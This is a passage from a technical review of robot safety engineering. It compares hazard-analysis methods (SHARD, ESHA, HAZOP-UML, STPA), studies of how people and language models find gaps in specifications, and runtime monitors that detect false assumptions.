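It is much harder to say how much of the benefit came from writing the requirements formally. The dressing expert reviewed every requirement before the translation began, then spent about ten hours discussing the unclear ones. A team that spent the same time with the expert but kept the requirements in ordinary English might also have asked what "timely" meant, though it probably would have had more trouble finding the conflict, which depends on a combination of conditions. A fair comparison would give both kinds of team the same requirements with known gaps and count how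 many each team found, but none of these projects did that. The dressing team didn't record how many points needed clarification or how the answers changed its first drafts, so the study doesn't show how often translation reveals problems.

The reports also come from a small group of researchers. Marie Farrell co-authored the dressing, rover and debris-removal studies and both studies of mission patterns, and researchers at NASA, where FRET was developed, worked on the rover. Their experience probably helped them use the tool well, and engineers new to it might find fewer problems or make more mistakes. Four experts in formal methods developed the rover for the study rather than taking it from a real mission. One of them also served as the expert on rovers, so there was no outside customer to disagree with their interpretation. The dressing team warns against generalising from its single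 case.

Even with a larger sample, the results would still depend on the original list. Suppose the people who analysed the dressing robot's hazards had never considered someone with a drip attached to one arm. None of the 146 requirements would cover the drip, and neither would any of the 117 formal ones, unless the expert happened to think of it during the discussions. The realisability check would give the same results, and a robot that pulled the drip out could satisfy every requirement.

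## What hazard analysis finds outside the task description

Hazard analysts usually go through a model of the system piece by piece and apply a fixed set of prompts, called guide words, to each piece, so that they rely less on luck to think of things like the drip in the dressing example. The results also depend on the model. If it describes only the robot's task, it may leave out the same things as the specification.

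### The robot waiter

*Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory analysed the hazards of a robot that serves drinks. They were contributing to ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots that includes a list of common hazards, and hoped to find more hazards for the list. They designed the robot in only enough detail to analyse it and didn't expect to build it.

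They began with a hierarchical task analysis whose top goal was to deliver an ordered drink to a customer. Five sub-tasks covered waiting for a customer, taking the order, fetching the drink from the bar, delivering it and checking that the customer was satisfied. Two more dealt with a drink that had run out and a customer who had left. The model therefore included failures, but only failures in serving drinks.

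The team also wrote down its assumptions, including these:

- The floor is flat and on a single storey, with no stairs to climb.
- Drinks come in stiff polystyrene cups with lids, or in plastic bottles, and none have handles.
- The bar table drains any spilled drink or staff clean it up promptly, so nothing leaks onto the main floor.
- A bartender, human or artificial, puts each drink in the correct area of the bar.

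The robot was supposed to work in a laboratory lounge, a restaurant, a bar, a home and a demonstration area at a robotics conference. The assumption about stairs is much more likely to hold in some of these places than in others.

The team then held six analysis sessions between April and June 2011. They used the guide words of SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method from the University of York. Each guide word describes a way in which a service can go wrong. In the waste store, they might produce these questions:

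| SHARD guide word | Meaning | Question for the waste-store robot |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The service doesn't happen when it should | What if the robot sends no reading? |
| Commission | The service happens when it shouldn't | What if it leaves the dock without a command? |
| Early | The service happens too soon | What if it takes a reading before reaching the marked spot? |
| Late | The service happens too late | What if a high reading takes an hour to arrive? |
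| Coarse | The value is impossible | What if it reports a negative dose? |
| Subtle | The value is possible but wrong | What if it reports a safe dose when the true dose is high? |

For the waiter's sub-task of picking up a drink, the team considered an arm that doesn't move, an arm that drives into the table and a gripper that holds the cup too weakly. If the storage compartment door fails to open, the arm could smash into it, spill the drink and leave sharp pieces on the floor. The team's recommendations included proximity sensors around the arm and a gripper that stops the cup from spinning. Because the work was slow, they applied the guide words to only part of the model.

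The guide words were good at exposing faults inside the robot. But the team's discussions kept moving from the failing part to the robot's surroundings, because the severity of a failure depended on those surroundings. A robot that crosses a room too fast might knock over a chair or hit a child. None of the guide words prompted the team to list the chair or the child, and the team mentioned only external features that were already part of the robot's mission.

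The way the team recorded causes may have contributed to this. They traced each hazard to a failure in some element of a standard software architecture, such as a sensor, a motor or the robot's map of the world, which left no obvious place for a cause outside the robot. For the waste store, the "subtle" question could lead an analyst to a faulty meter or to the concrete shield in front of the racks, but an analyst who looks only at the robot's components would miss the shield.

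The evidence is the team's own account of its discussions, and the same people designed the robot, analysed it and judged the method. They explain clearly why the guide words missed external features, but they didn't count how many.

### Mission and non-mission tasks

Dogramadzi and colleagues concluded that they had specified what the robot needed to do to serve drinks (its mission tasks) but not what it needed to do to exist safely in a café (its non-mission tasks). Non-mission tasks deal with encounters that designers can reasonably foresee but don't expect often, such as a child running across the robot's path, and keep the robot ready for use between missions.

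The team came to think non-mission tasks may make up the great majority of what an autonomous robot has to do. They formed this impression during the sessions, where the number of non-mission encounters grew much faster than the number of mission ones. The true proportion will depend on the robot and the place. If the team is right, finding these tasks becomes the largest part of the design work, and a specification based only on the mission could omit most of the behaviour that matters for safety.

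The team also uses this distinction to separate automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system, such as an industrial machine or a driverless railway, performs only mission tasks. Either its designers keep everything else out of its surroundings, or people supervise it and deal with whatever else comes up. An autonomous system, such as a robot waiter or a rover on another planet, has to handle non-mission encounters by itself. Leahy and colleagues made a similar distinction when they excluded the assembly-plant robot from their definition of autonomy.

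On this account, the waste-store team can make its robot less autonomous by locking the store during patrols. The robot then doesn't need to recognise a kneeling technician, but "nobody is inside" becomes an environment assumption that someone has to keep true.

The team also warns that a manufacturer who has applied every SHARD guide word to every task may believe that the hazard assessment is finished, although none of the guide words covers the robot's surroundings. The team found the same gap in earlier published analyses of a robotic walker and a therapeutic robot for disabled children. Both covered the robot's intended use but not the other things it might meet.

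### Surveying the surroundings

The team's remedy was Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), intended to help manufacturers show that they had looked for all reasonably foreseeable hazards. Analysts start from the place where the robot will work and list what is there, whether or not it has anything to do with the mission. The guide words sort these things into three groups:

- Environmental features: areas, surfaces, fixed features such as walls, ambient conditions such as light, and anything else in the background.
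- Obstacles and simple objects: things that look to the robot like points, lines, surfaces or solid volumes. Solid objects may be fixed, movable or already moving.
- Agents: automatic machines, other robots, animals and people.

For each item, the analysts describe the normal interaction, ask how it could fail, write down the consequences and choose safety measures. The fullest example comes from a later study of a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. Its entry for a staircase includes the following:

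| Step | Entry for the staircase |
|---|---|
| Describe the normal interaction | The robot has wheels and can't climb stairs |
| Ask how the interaction could fail | The robot doesn't notice the stairs and drives on, or mistakes them for a wall |
| Write down the consequences | It falls downstairs, breaks, damages property or hits the user |
| Change the design or the place | Use a care home without stairs, or put a baby gate at the top |
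| Add safeguards | Fit a sensor that points at the floor and a protective stop |
| Instruct users | Teach them that the robot can't climb stairs |

Before their analysis began, the robot waiter's designers assumed there would be no stairs. ESHA requires an analyst to consider what happens if there are. One of the proposed measures, a care home without stairs, turns the hazard back into an assumption, but the analysis now records why that assumption matters.

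ESHA also produced a different result for the waiter scenario when four people tried it for less than two hours at a project workshop in September 2011. One of the first items on their worksheet was water or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall over. The SHARD sessions had mentioned spills as something the robot might cause, but the workshop group treated a spill as a hazard the robot might drive through, like the wet floor in the waste store.

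The comparison was not controlled. The workshop group needed help from the method's developers, and its members ignored one column of the worksheet because they found it too hard to fill in. In a second workshop exercise, on a search-and-rescue robot, nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to judge with confidence which hazards were missing.

The care-home study was the most extensive of these trials, but one master's student did most of the work, with fellow students and supervisors joining some sessions. The student listed the features by brainstorming rather than by surveying a care home, and worked through only some of them. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some entries. This approach was possible because most people know roughly what a home contains, which is not true of a nuclear store or a mine.

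A guide word can cover something without prompting an analyst to think of it. The developers argued that their guide words were logically complete because everything is either background or an object, and every object has some shape. Even so, an analyst considering "humans" could list only the operator in the control room and miss the technician behind the rack. The categories also work better for things a camera can see. Water and concrete shields fit easily, but contamination on the wheels has no visible shape, so analysts would probably have to think of it under "other features".

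In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) withdrew the stronger claim. They conceded that the guide words of ESHA, which Harper had helped to develop, lack "any objective proof of completeness" because nobody had derived them from first principles. Trials until then had been small or partial, and most participants were robotics researchers and students, with few safety practitioners. Their generally positive comments are weak evidence that the method finds enough hazards.

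Harper and Caleb-Solly's proposed solution is to base the guide words on an ontology, a formal classification of everything that exists in some domain. The most general layer would define things such as objects, events and boundaries. A second layer would cover a domain such as roads, and a third an application such as driverless cars. They think they can make the first layer complete but expect gaps from the second layer onwards. Even if engineers could list every element of a road, for example, they couldn't list every road those elements might form. With the ontology, analysts would at least know where the gaps are.

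A thorough survey also takes a lot of work. Dogramadzi and colleagues believe ESHA is practical for simple robots with few tasks in predictable places. With more tasks and places, there are too many possible encounters to list by hand, and the researchers expect more sophisticated robots to need some way of identifying new hazards as they work.

### HAZOP-UML and STPA

Other methods are also based on a model of the system but include more of the people around the robot. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry, where analysts combine a quantity such as temperature with a guide word such as "more" to get a deviation, such as "temperature too high". *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies the guide words to diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a common notation for software design. The diagrams show what people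 use the robot for, the messages between people and the robot, and the robot's modes of operation.

One of the robots was a walker that helps patients in care centres to stand, walk and sit down. Standing up has nine conditions, including that the robot is in front of the patient and that its battery has enough charge. Combining these conditions with six guide words gives 54 possible deviations. For example, if the robot is not in front of the patient, the patient may try to stand anyway and fall.

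For the whole walker, an analyst considered 993 deviations of conditions and messages and judged 297 worth interpreting. A separate check of the robot's modes added more deviations. The final list contained 16 hazards. A safety analyst and robotics experts had found only six of these in a workshop, using an ordinary preliminary hazard analysis.

HAZOP-UML's own results supplied the list of hazards, so its score of 16 out of 16 is less impressive than it looks. It could have scored lower only if the workshop had found a hazard that it missed. The comparison does show that writing out the scenarios helped. The workshop never mentioned that the walker might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, but HAZOP-UML produced this hazard from just one of its deviations. The list also includes collisions with people other than the patient. These entries partly answer the complaint that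 Dogramadzi and colleagues made about an earlier analysis of the same walker.

However, the diagrams don't represent conditions such as light level, and Guiochet calls this an open problem. He also says that the method doesn't identify every hazard. Its main practical strength is that it takes little effort, since each of his three robot studies required less than half a month of one person's time.

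System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, starts from the observation that accidents can happen when every component works as its designers intended. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive. They then ask when each command would be unsafe:

1. Nobody gives the command when the situation requires it.
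2. Someone or something gives it when it causes a hazard.
3. It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. It stops too soon or goes on too long.

Next, the analysts look for reasons this might happen, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about what the robot is doing. Finally, they write constraints to prevent it. In the waste store, the second question applied to "drive to B" becomes "when would driving to B cause harm?" An analyst might answer "when someone is kneeling behind a rack", even though the model doesn't include a technician. Dogramadzi and colleagues thought the accident theory behind STPA might help with non-mission encounters for reasons like this, but had not yet tried it.

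Guiochet sees two main differences between the methods. STPA doesn't model scenarios and treats users as controllers, which he considers an unclear way to describe people interacting with a robot. It also concentrates on chains of cause and consequence, whereas HAZOP-UML aims only to find the hazards. The four methods could each lead to the technician by a different route:

| Method | What analysts go through | How the technician could come up |
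|---|---|---|
| SHARD | The services the robot provides | Someone asks who might be nearby when the robot moves unexpectedly |
| HAZOP-UML | Conditions and messages in each scenario | A scenario includes a technician, or a condition says that the room is empty |
| STPA | Commands and feedback | Someone asks when a command to drive would cause harm |
| ESHA | Things in the surroundings | The category "humans" prompts someone to list everyone who enters |

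In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position during a breast X-ray, because the radiation prevents staff from doing so. The team first worked out the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with relevant disabilities. It then used SHARD to look for deviations in the procedure and STPA to look for unsafe actions arising from how people interact with the robot.

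Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about the robot's state, with no broken component involved. One example of a premature action would be releasing the patient before carers are ready to take over. The team used the findings to revise its safety requirements and add new ones. The team gave the two methods different jobs, so the study can't show which is better at finding hazards.

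An older experiment did compare methods, though on software. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants who used STPA scored 12% higher for effectiveness than those who listed component failures and 21% higher than those who worked backwards from an accident with a fault tree. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively, so some of STPA's advantage could come from the extra time.

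### Four methods in three mines

In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, a University of Queensland study, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tested methods on three hypothetical cases: driverless haul trucks at a surface mine, an automated underground coal face and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Each case had a one-day workshop in 2021 with eight or nine industry participants and four researchers.

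Beforehand, the researchers and participants agreed a scope for each case. They listed the people, locations, equipment, activities and period that the analysis would include, and had a separate column for what it would exclude. Each group then applied four methods in the same order, with about 75 minutes for each:

- HAZID, a broad discussion of possible hazards, familiar from ordinary mining practice.
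- FMECA (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis), which ranks the ways in which components can fail.
- SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience), which examines the information people need and how they might respond, including by guessing, copying others or doing nothing.
- STPA.

Participants found HAZID easy, but said it depends on people who know a system's history, which makes it harder to use on new technology. They had trouble applying FMECA to interactions between people and machines. SAfER gave new insights into how operators make decisions, though no group completed it. The STPA diagram took time to draw but made the interactions clearer.

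The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were close:

| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The gap between the best and worst effectiveness scores is only 0.26 of a point. The researchers also measured how far participants agreed, using the ratio

−Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ / ln 5

where Pᵢ is the share of participants who chose rating i. The ratio is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all five. Participants agreed most about the effectiveness of STPA, and Hassall and colleagues suggest that it might overtake SAfER with more data.

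These scores are opinions about the methods and don't show what share of the hazards each one missed. The researchers report that all four methods produced similar information. Every group discussed the case with HAZID before it reached STPA, so the later methods may have benefited from the earlier ones or suffered from participants' fatigue. Participants were volunteers, and the researchers have no ratings from the haulage group after it tried the methods.

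The researchers conclude that no single method was enough for any of the cases, and they propose combining parts of several. The waiter study supports combining methods for a different reason, which is that analysts who survey the surroundings and then examine the commands work from two different models, and one may include what the other omits.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Language models can fill in long hazard tables much faster than people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model writes the contents of an STPA while ordinary code controls the structure. The model first proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. The code then creates four slots for every command, one for each way the command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

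The developers call this "completeness by construction", but it is a form of internal completeness. Suppose a model of the waste store has two controllers, the operator and the robot's software, each with three commands. The code creates 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 slots, and the table will look thorough once they are filled. Including a technician who can shut the door would add four more slots, but the code can't detect that these are missing if the model leaves the technician out.

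Five models used the tool on the same three systems: an emergency braking system for cars, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed the fewest unsafe control actions, an average of 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed the most, an average of 183. The choice of model can therefore change the size of the analysis fourfold. A longer list may contain more real hazards or more repetition, so the counts don't measure what share of the hazards each model missed. In one model's results, the tool marked eight cut-off answers as "not applicable". A log records what happened, but someone who read only the table could think the model had finished those answers.

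In a separate test that did count omissions, Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, then searched the results for eight safety principles they had derived beforehand, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A pair of weaker models missed five of the eight, while a stronger pair missed none. The search relied on matching words, and the system was software, not a robot. Still, the result suggests that figures from older models may underestimate what newer ones can do.

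*SAFARI* (2026) provides a larger test, with 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses of road vehicles. A model receives a description of a driving situation and has to state the hazard, the hazardous event and who is at risk. The models' two main weaknesses were interpreting hazards in context and judging whether people could control the situation. Since the test supplies the situation, it doesn't measure whether a model would think of it unprompted.

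Models can also examine the surroundings directly, much as an ESHA analyst would. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o looked for 19 hazards that researchers placed in a virtual environment. It missed one, a gas cylinder partly or wholly hidden behind another object, and raised four false alarms. The miss rate is low for an old model, but the researchers chose the hazards, and nearly all were in plain view.

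*WAtcher* (2026) compares newer models on a narrower job, judging whether a robot arm's next action is dangerous. Most detected collisions well when the commands described how far the robot's hand would move. When the commands instead gave joint positions for a two-armed robot, the GPT models detected 10 or 11 of 17 collisions and every other model detected five or fewer. The joint positions made the danger much harder for the models to recognise.

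A high detection rate can also hide poor judgement. In questions about a robot cutting with a knife near a person's hand, eight models detected every dangerous case, but seven of them also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. Those seven were reacting to the knife, not to the position of the hand. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged 14% of the safe cases.

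## How well people and language models notice gaps in a specification

Most of the models in the knife test raised too many alarms, whereas people who review robot specifications tend to approve too much. Researchers have tested people and models on several tasks, including judging a specification, translating a sentence into logic and finding a missing sentence, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

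### Approving a specification that is too weak

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge specifications for a simulated team playing capture the flag on a grid. The team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding opponents, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 specifications, each with a map. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Participants chose one of three answers:

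- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it and still loses.

The third answer describes a specification with a gap. Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, but a person who always chose the first answer could expect to score 50%, because half of the specifications were sound.

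Participants usually approved a specification, whether it was sound or allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of the waste-store specification could do the same by picturing a patrol that visits both marked spots without incident. To find the gap, the reviewer has to picture a patrol that obeys every line of the specification and still hits the technician.

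Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main obstacle. Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their scores. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues review, computer scientists trained in the specification language Z reverted to everyday reasoning when a specification mentioned real things. Someone who knows how doors work may assume facts about the waste-store door that the specification doesn't state.

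In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make reviewers check specifications more carefully. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each question had only two possible answers this time, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software blocked any route that broke the specification.

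| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the specification only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The researchers excluded eight people who had given up, which left about 15 in each group, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

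Drawing routes correctly didn't always help. When a specification was flawed, routes drawn with wrong answers satisfied it more often than routes drawn with right answers. So participants could understand the rules well enough to draw successful routes and still miss the one that failed. One participant described a more promising tactic of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show reviewers runs that only just satisfy a specification, but they haven't tested this.

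Most participants in both studies were members of the public, and engineers who know the site might do better. But the task was easier than a real review in that the map showed everything that mattered and participants knew exactly what counted as losing. A reviewer in the waste store might not know that contaminated wheels count as a failure.

### Losing part of a requirement in translation

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues became interested in how people understand temporal logic after a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

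Greenman, Prasad and colleagues ran five more surveys in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Three compared ordinary linear temporal logic with a variant for runs that end. In this variant, if each patrol of the waste store counts as one run, "the robot eventually sends a reading" means that it sends one before the patrol ends.

| Participants | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
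|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 22 British students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a temporal logic symposium and its circle, 2023 | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students before a lecture on the logic, 2022 | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course after it | 39% | 63% |

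The groups answered different sets of questions, so the table can't be used to rank them. But every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when describing them. Practice probably helps. The British students were taking a course built around this kind of logic, and in 2023 they correctly answered 92% of an earlier set of questions on the ordinary version. The logic students of 2021 were asked to check only the grammar of their formulas, and Greenman and colleagues say that a tool for checking meaning might have prevented some errors.

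The most common writing error in the 2022 paper was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants the waste-store robot to send an alarm, s, whenever the dose is high, h, and writes

h → F s

Without G in front, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If the dose is low when the robot leaves the dock, the robot satisfies the formula even if it never sends an alarm. Some students also assumed that things stay as they are unless a formula changes them. The planning language PDDL follows that convention, but temporal logic doesn't. The formula F o requires the door to be open at some moment and allows it to shut at the next.

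These mistakes remove part of a requirement, but a second reader can still compare the result with the English sentence. Neither set of surveys asked whether the English sentences covered everything that mattered.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a way to specify a task without writing formulas. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and software, which can start from millions of candidate formulas, discards any that are inconsistent with a label. This suits someone who knows what the robot should do but can't express it in logic. However, the user can judge only what an example shows, so the labels can't rule out skids on a wet floor if the examples don't record water.

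### Deleting requirements on purpose

Researchers usually measure how well a method finds missing requirements by deleting something from a finished document, so that they know what is missing.

*An empirical study on the potential usefulness of domain models* (Arora, Sabetzadeh and Briand, 2019) used requirements from three industrial projects. Experts on each project drew a domain model, a diagram of the main concepts in their field and the relations between them. A diagram of the waste store might have boxes for the robot, the drums, the door and the technician, and a line showing that the technician enters room B. If no requirement mentions the technician, an analyst who compares the diagram with the requirements has a reason to ask why.

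The researchers took 35 requirements from each project and recorded which parts of the diagram each one referred to. A program then deleted requirements at random, in growing numbers, and counted the parts of the diagram that were no longer mentioned. It repeated this 100 times. Deleting ten requirements left 23.4% of the diagram unmentioned in the first project, 22.7% in the second and 15.3% in the third.

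The third project's figure was lower partly because its requirements referred to each concept 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 times in the other two projects. If the waste-store team forgets one requirement about the door but six others mention the door, the diagram won't reveal the omission.

Missing details were even harder to detect. In the first project, deleting five whole requirements removed every mention of 12.5% of the diagram's elements, while deleting five conditions did so for only 1.5%. Across the projects, the diagrams were on average 4.4 times as sensitive to a missing requirement as to a missing condition, constraint or object. This is a serious weakness when checking specifications for robots, whose safety often depends on such details. If someone deletes "at least once every 24 hours" from the patrol requirement, the requirement still mentions the robot,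 the rooms and the readings, so the diagram may not reveal the deletion.

Arora and colleagues measured whether the diagrams contained clues, but didn't test whether analysts would notice them. Some clues would also be false, because writers deliberately leave certain background concepts out of their requirements.

*Improving Requirements Completeness* replaced the diagram with BERT, an early language model that predicts blanked-out words. The researchers hid part of each requirements document, blanked out words in the rest and had BERT suggest 15 words for each blank. They then counted how many of the suggestions matched terms that appeared only in the hidden part. After tuning the method on 20 documents, they tested it on another 20:

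| Share of the document hidden | Missing terms that BERT hinted at | Suggestions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 40% | 12% |
| One tenth | 39% | 2% |

BERT found about the same share of the missing terms whether half or a tenth of the text was hidden, but its suggestions took more work to check when the document was more complete. About one suggestion in eight was useful with half of the text hidden, compared with about one in 44 with a tenth hidden. Filtering removed irrelevant suggestions but also some good ones. With half of the text hidden, the strictest filter made 48% of the suggestions relevant but halved the share of missing terms found, to 20%. The paper predicted that newer generative models would do better. Even a correct suggestion was only a relevant word, so an engineer who saw "contamination" on the list would still have to work out what requirement was missing.

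The researchers in these experiments could only delete requirements that somebody had already written. The results therefore show how well a method recovers conditions that at least one person thought of, but not how well it would find one that nobody on the project had considered. They still allow a fair comparison between methods tested on the same deletions.

Random deletion may also make gaps easier to find than they are in practice. A team that never thinks about water will omit every requirement about it, but random deletion usually leaves related requirements in place, which can make the missing one easier to notice. *Improving Requirements Completeness* acknowledges that simulated gaps may not resemble real ones and calls for studies in which domain experts identify genuine omissions.

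### What current language models find

A language model could correctly translate "visit both rooms at least once every 24 hours" into logic, and the formula would still omit the technician. Translation accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether a model would notice the omission.

The clearest comparison between finding errors and finding omissions comes from outside robotics. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) asked language models to correct lists of acceptable answers. In one experiment, the lists contained words with a particular meaning. When two words were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time. The models were willing to make additions, proposing about 1.1 per list even when nothing was missing.

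A second experiment used lists with exact membership rules, so there was no doubt about what belonged. The reviewing model beat chance by 0.28 at catching items that had been deliberately added, but by only 0.04 at recovering ones that had been deliberately removed. More capable models were more likely to add items, but no better at finding the missing ones.

Models may miss gaps partly because a gap gives them nothing to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave 14 models both an original document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The models found omissions harder to identify than insertions, but putting a marker wherever text was missing improved their performance by 35.7% on average. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the effect of the markers suggests that templates could help. An empty timing field in a FRET sentence marks a gap in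 a similar way, if the software shows it to the reviewer and doesn't silently fill in a default.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, tested language models on engineering requirements, including 13 for a robotic manipulator on the International Space Station. Experts judged the requirements against the quality criteria of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic then did the same in 100 separate runs. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems the experts had identified, with a false-alarm rate of 11%.

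The models almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness, which take engineering judgement to recognize. These are problems with requirements already on the list, so the result doesn't directly measure how well models find missing ones. It is still discouraging, because an engineer also needs to understand the job to notice a missing requirement. Some of the ten models were several generations old, but Shefa and colleagues found that newer models weren't consistently better.

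Models can also write specifications that look more complete than they are. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), mostly small, open models wrote requirements documents that typically scored 4 for completeness and 4 or 5 for clarity, but 2 or 3 for fidelity. Reviewers of a clear and apparently complete document may be less inclined to look for gaps, as people were in the experiments Leveson cited.

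Models look more promising as a source of suggestions. *ReqBrain* (2025) trained a model to write requirements. Human evaluators couldn't reliably distinguish its requirements from those written by people, and they generally agreed that its suggestions were missing from the specification they had been given. This shows that a model can propose additions that people consider worthwhile, but not what share of the missing requirements it found, because nobody knew how many there were.

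The waste-store team can easily ask a model "what have we left out?", and the answer might include contaminated wheels. But the team shouldn't treat a short or empty list of suggestions as evidence that little is missing.

### How engineers decide what to include

Experiments with finished documents can't show how engineers chose the contents. *Setting AI in context* (2022) reports interviews with people who develop automated driving, including a manager, a function developer and a system engineer. The interviewers first gave participants SAE International's description of an operational design domain (ODD), because people might otherwise use terms differently. They then asked about the strengths and problems of several example definitions, and how participants derive a description of the vehicle's surroundings from its use cases.

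A use case describes a job that the system should do, so starting from use cases carries the same risk as the robot waiter's task analysis, which covered serving drinks but not a child running across the café. Interviews can reveal such habits among engineers, but they rely on what engineers remember and are willing to report, so they can't uncover conditions that the engineers never thought of.

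Engineers also have to decide when to stop looking for gaps. The experts who worked with Arora and colleagues aimed for "feasible completeness", stopping when further improvements to the diagram seemed less worthwhile than accepting it as it was. They spent six to eight hours with the researchers on each project, as well as time of their own. The rule is practical, and many teams probably do something similar without naming it, but it depends on the experts' estimate of what another addition would be worth.

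## Robots that meet conditions their models left out

Every team eventually stops looking for gaps in its model and deploys the robot with those that remain. Several research groups accept this and try to make robots cope with missing conditions as they meet them. Their methods range from monitors that raise an alarm to planners that add new objects to the robot's model.

### Leaving the envelope and describing it wrongly

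A robot's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it works properly. Leahy and colleagues distinguish a robot that has left its envelope from one whose model describes the envelope wrongly. Suppose the waste-store robot needs working lights and a dry floor, but its model lists only the lights. A runtime monitor built from that model would detect a failed light but, like an ODD monitor, would miss a wet floor.

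A robot that leaves its operating envelope can try to return to it, but if the envelope was described incorrectly, the robot may not know where the limits are. Leahy and colleagues point out that runtime monitoring and related methods that flag unfamiliar inputs to neural networks were not designed to detect a model that no longer matches reality. They call for new methods that can tell whether a robot has left a correctly described envelope or the description itself is wrong.

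Comparing the model's predictions with what happens is a partial solution. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats the model as a hypothesis and keeps testing it while the robot runs. A simple test of this kind in the waste store might concern how often the robot overshoots its marked spot. Suppose the model predicts an overshoot on 1% of drives, and the monitor compares this with an alternative of 10%. The monitor's score starts at 1 and changes after each drive:

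- An overshoot multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10.
- A normal stop multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91.

If the model is right, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the robot runs. Three overshoots in the first 27 drives are enough to reach 100, since 10³ × (0.90 / 0.99)²⁴ ≈ 101. After months of normal stops, the score would be so low that the alarm would come late, so a practical monitor needs a more elaborate rule.

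This monitor can react to a wet floor without a variable for water, because skids change where the robot stops, which the model predicts. It can't detect contaminated wheels, because they don't affect the stopping position. It also needs several skids before it raises the alarm, and the first might already have sent the robot into a rack.

Other monitors don't need a formal model. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor for robots controlled by neural networks. Engineers build it from successful runs and a description of the task. Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans for its next few movements are consistent, and uses a model that interprets video to check whether the task is progressing. It can catch failures that nobody listed, but a robot that takes every reading on time while spreading contamination would probably pass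 both checks. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), runtime monitoring can handle more complex systems than model checking can, but it gives weaker guarantees.

### Repairing a false assumption

A robot that detects a false assumption still has to decide what to do. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with a controller that a synthesis tool has built to be correct under stated assumptions. In the paper's main example, a robot carries a cup between two tables in a factory. The specification assumes that the cup changes between full and empty only on a table, and forbids an empty cup in one region. While the robot is carrying a full cup towards that region, the cup becomes empty.

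The software then tries to repair the controller:

1. It relaxes the false assumption to allow the change that has just occurred.
2. A language model proposes new skills, each with a starting state, an end state and any states in between.
3. A checking program tests whether the specification is realisable with the new skills.
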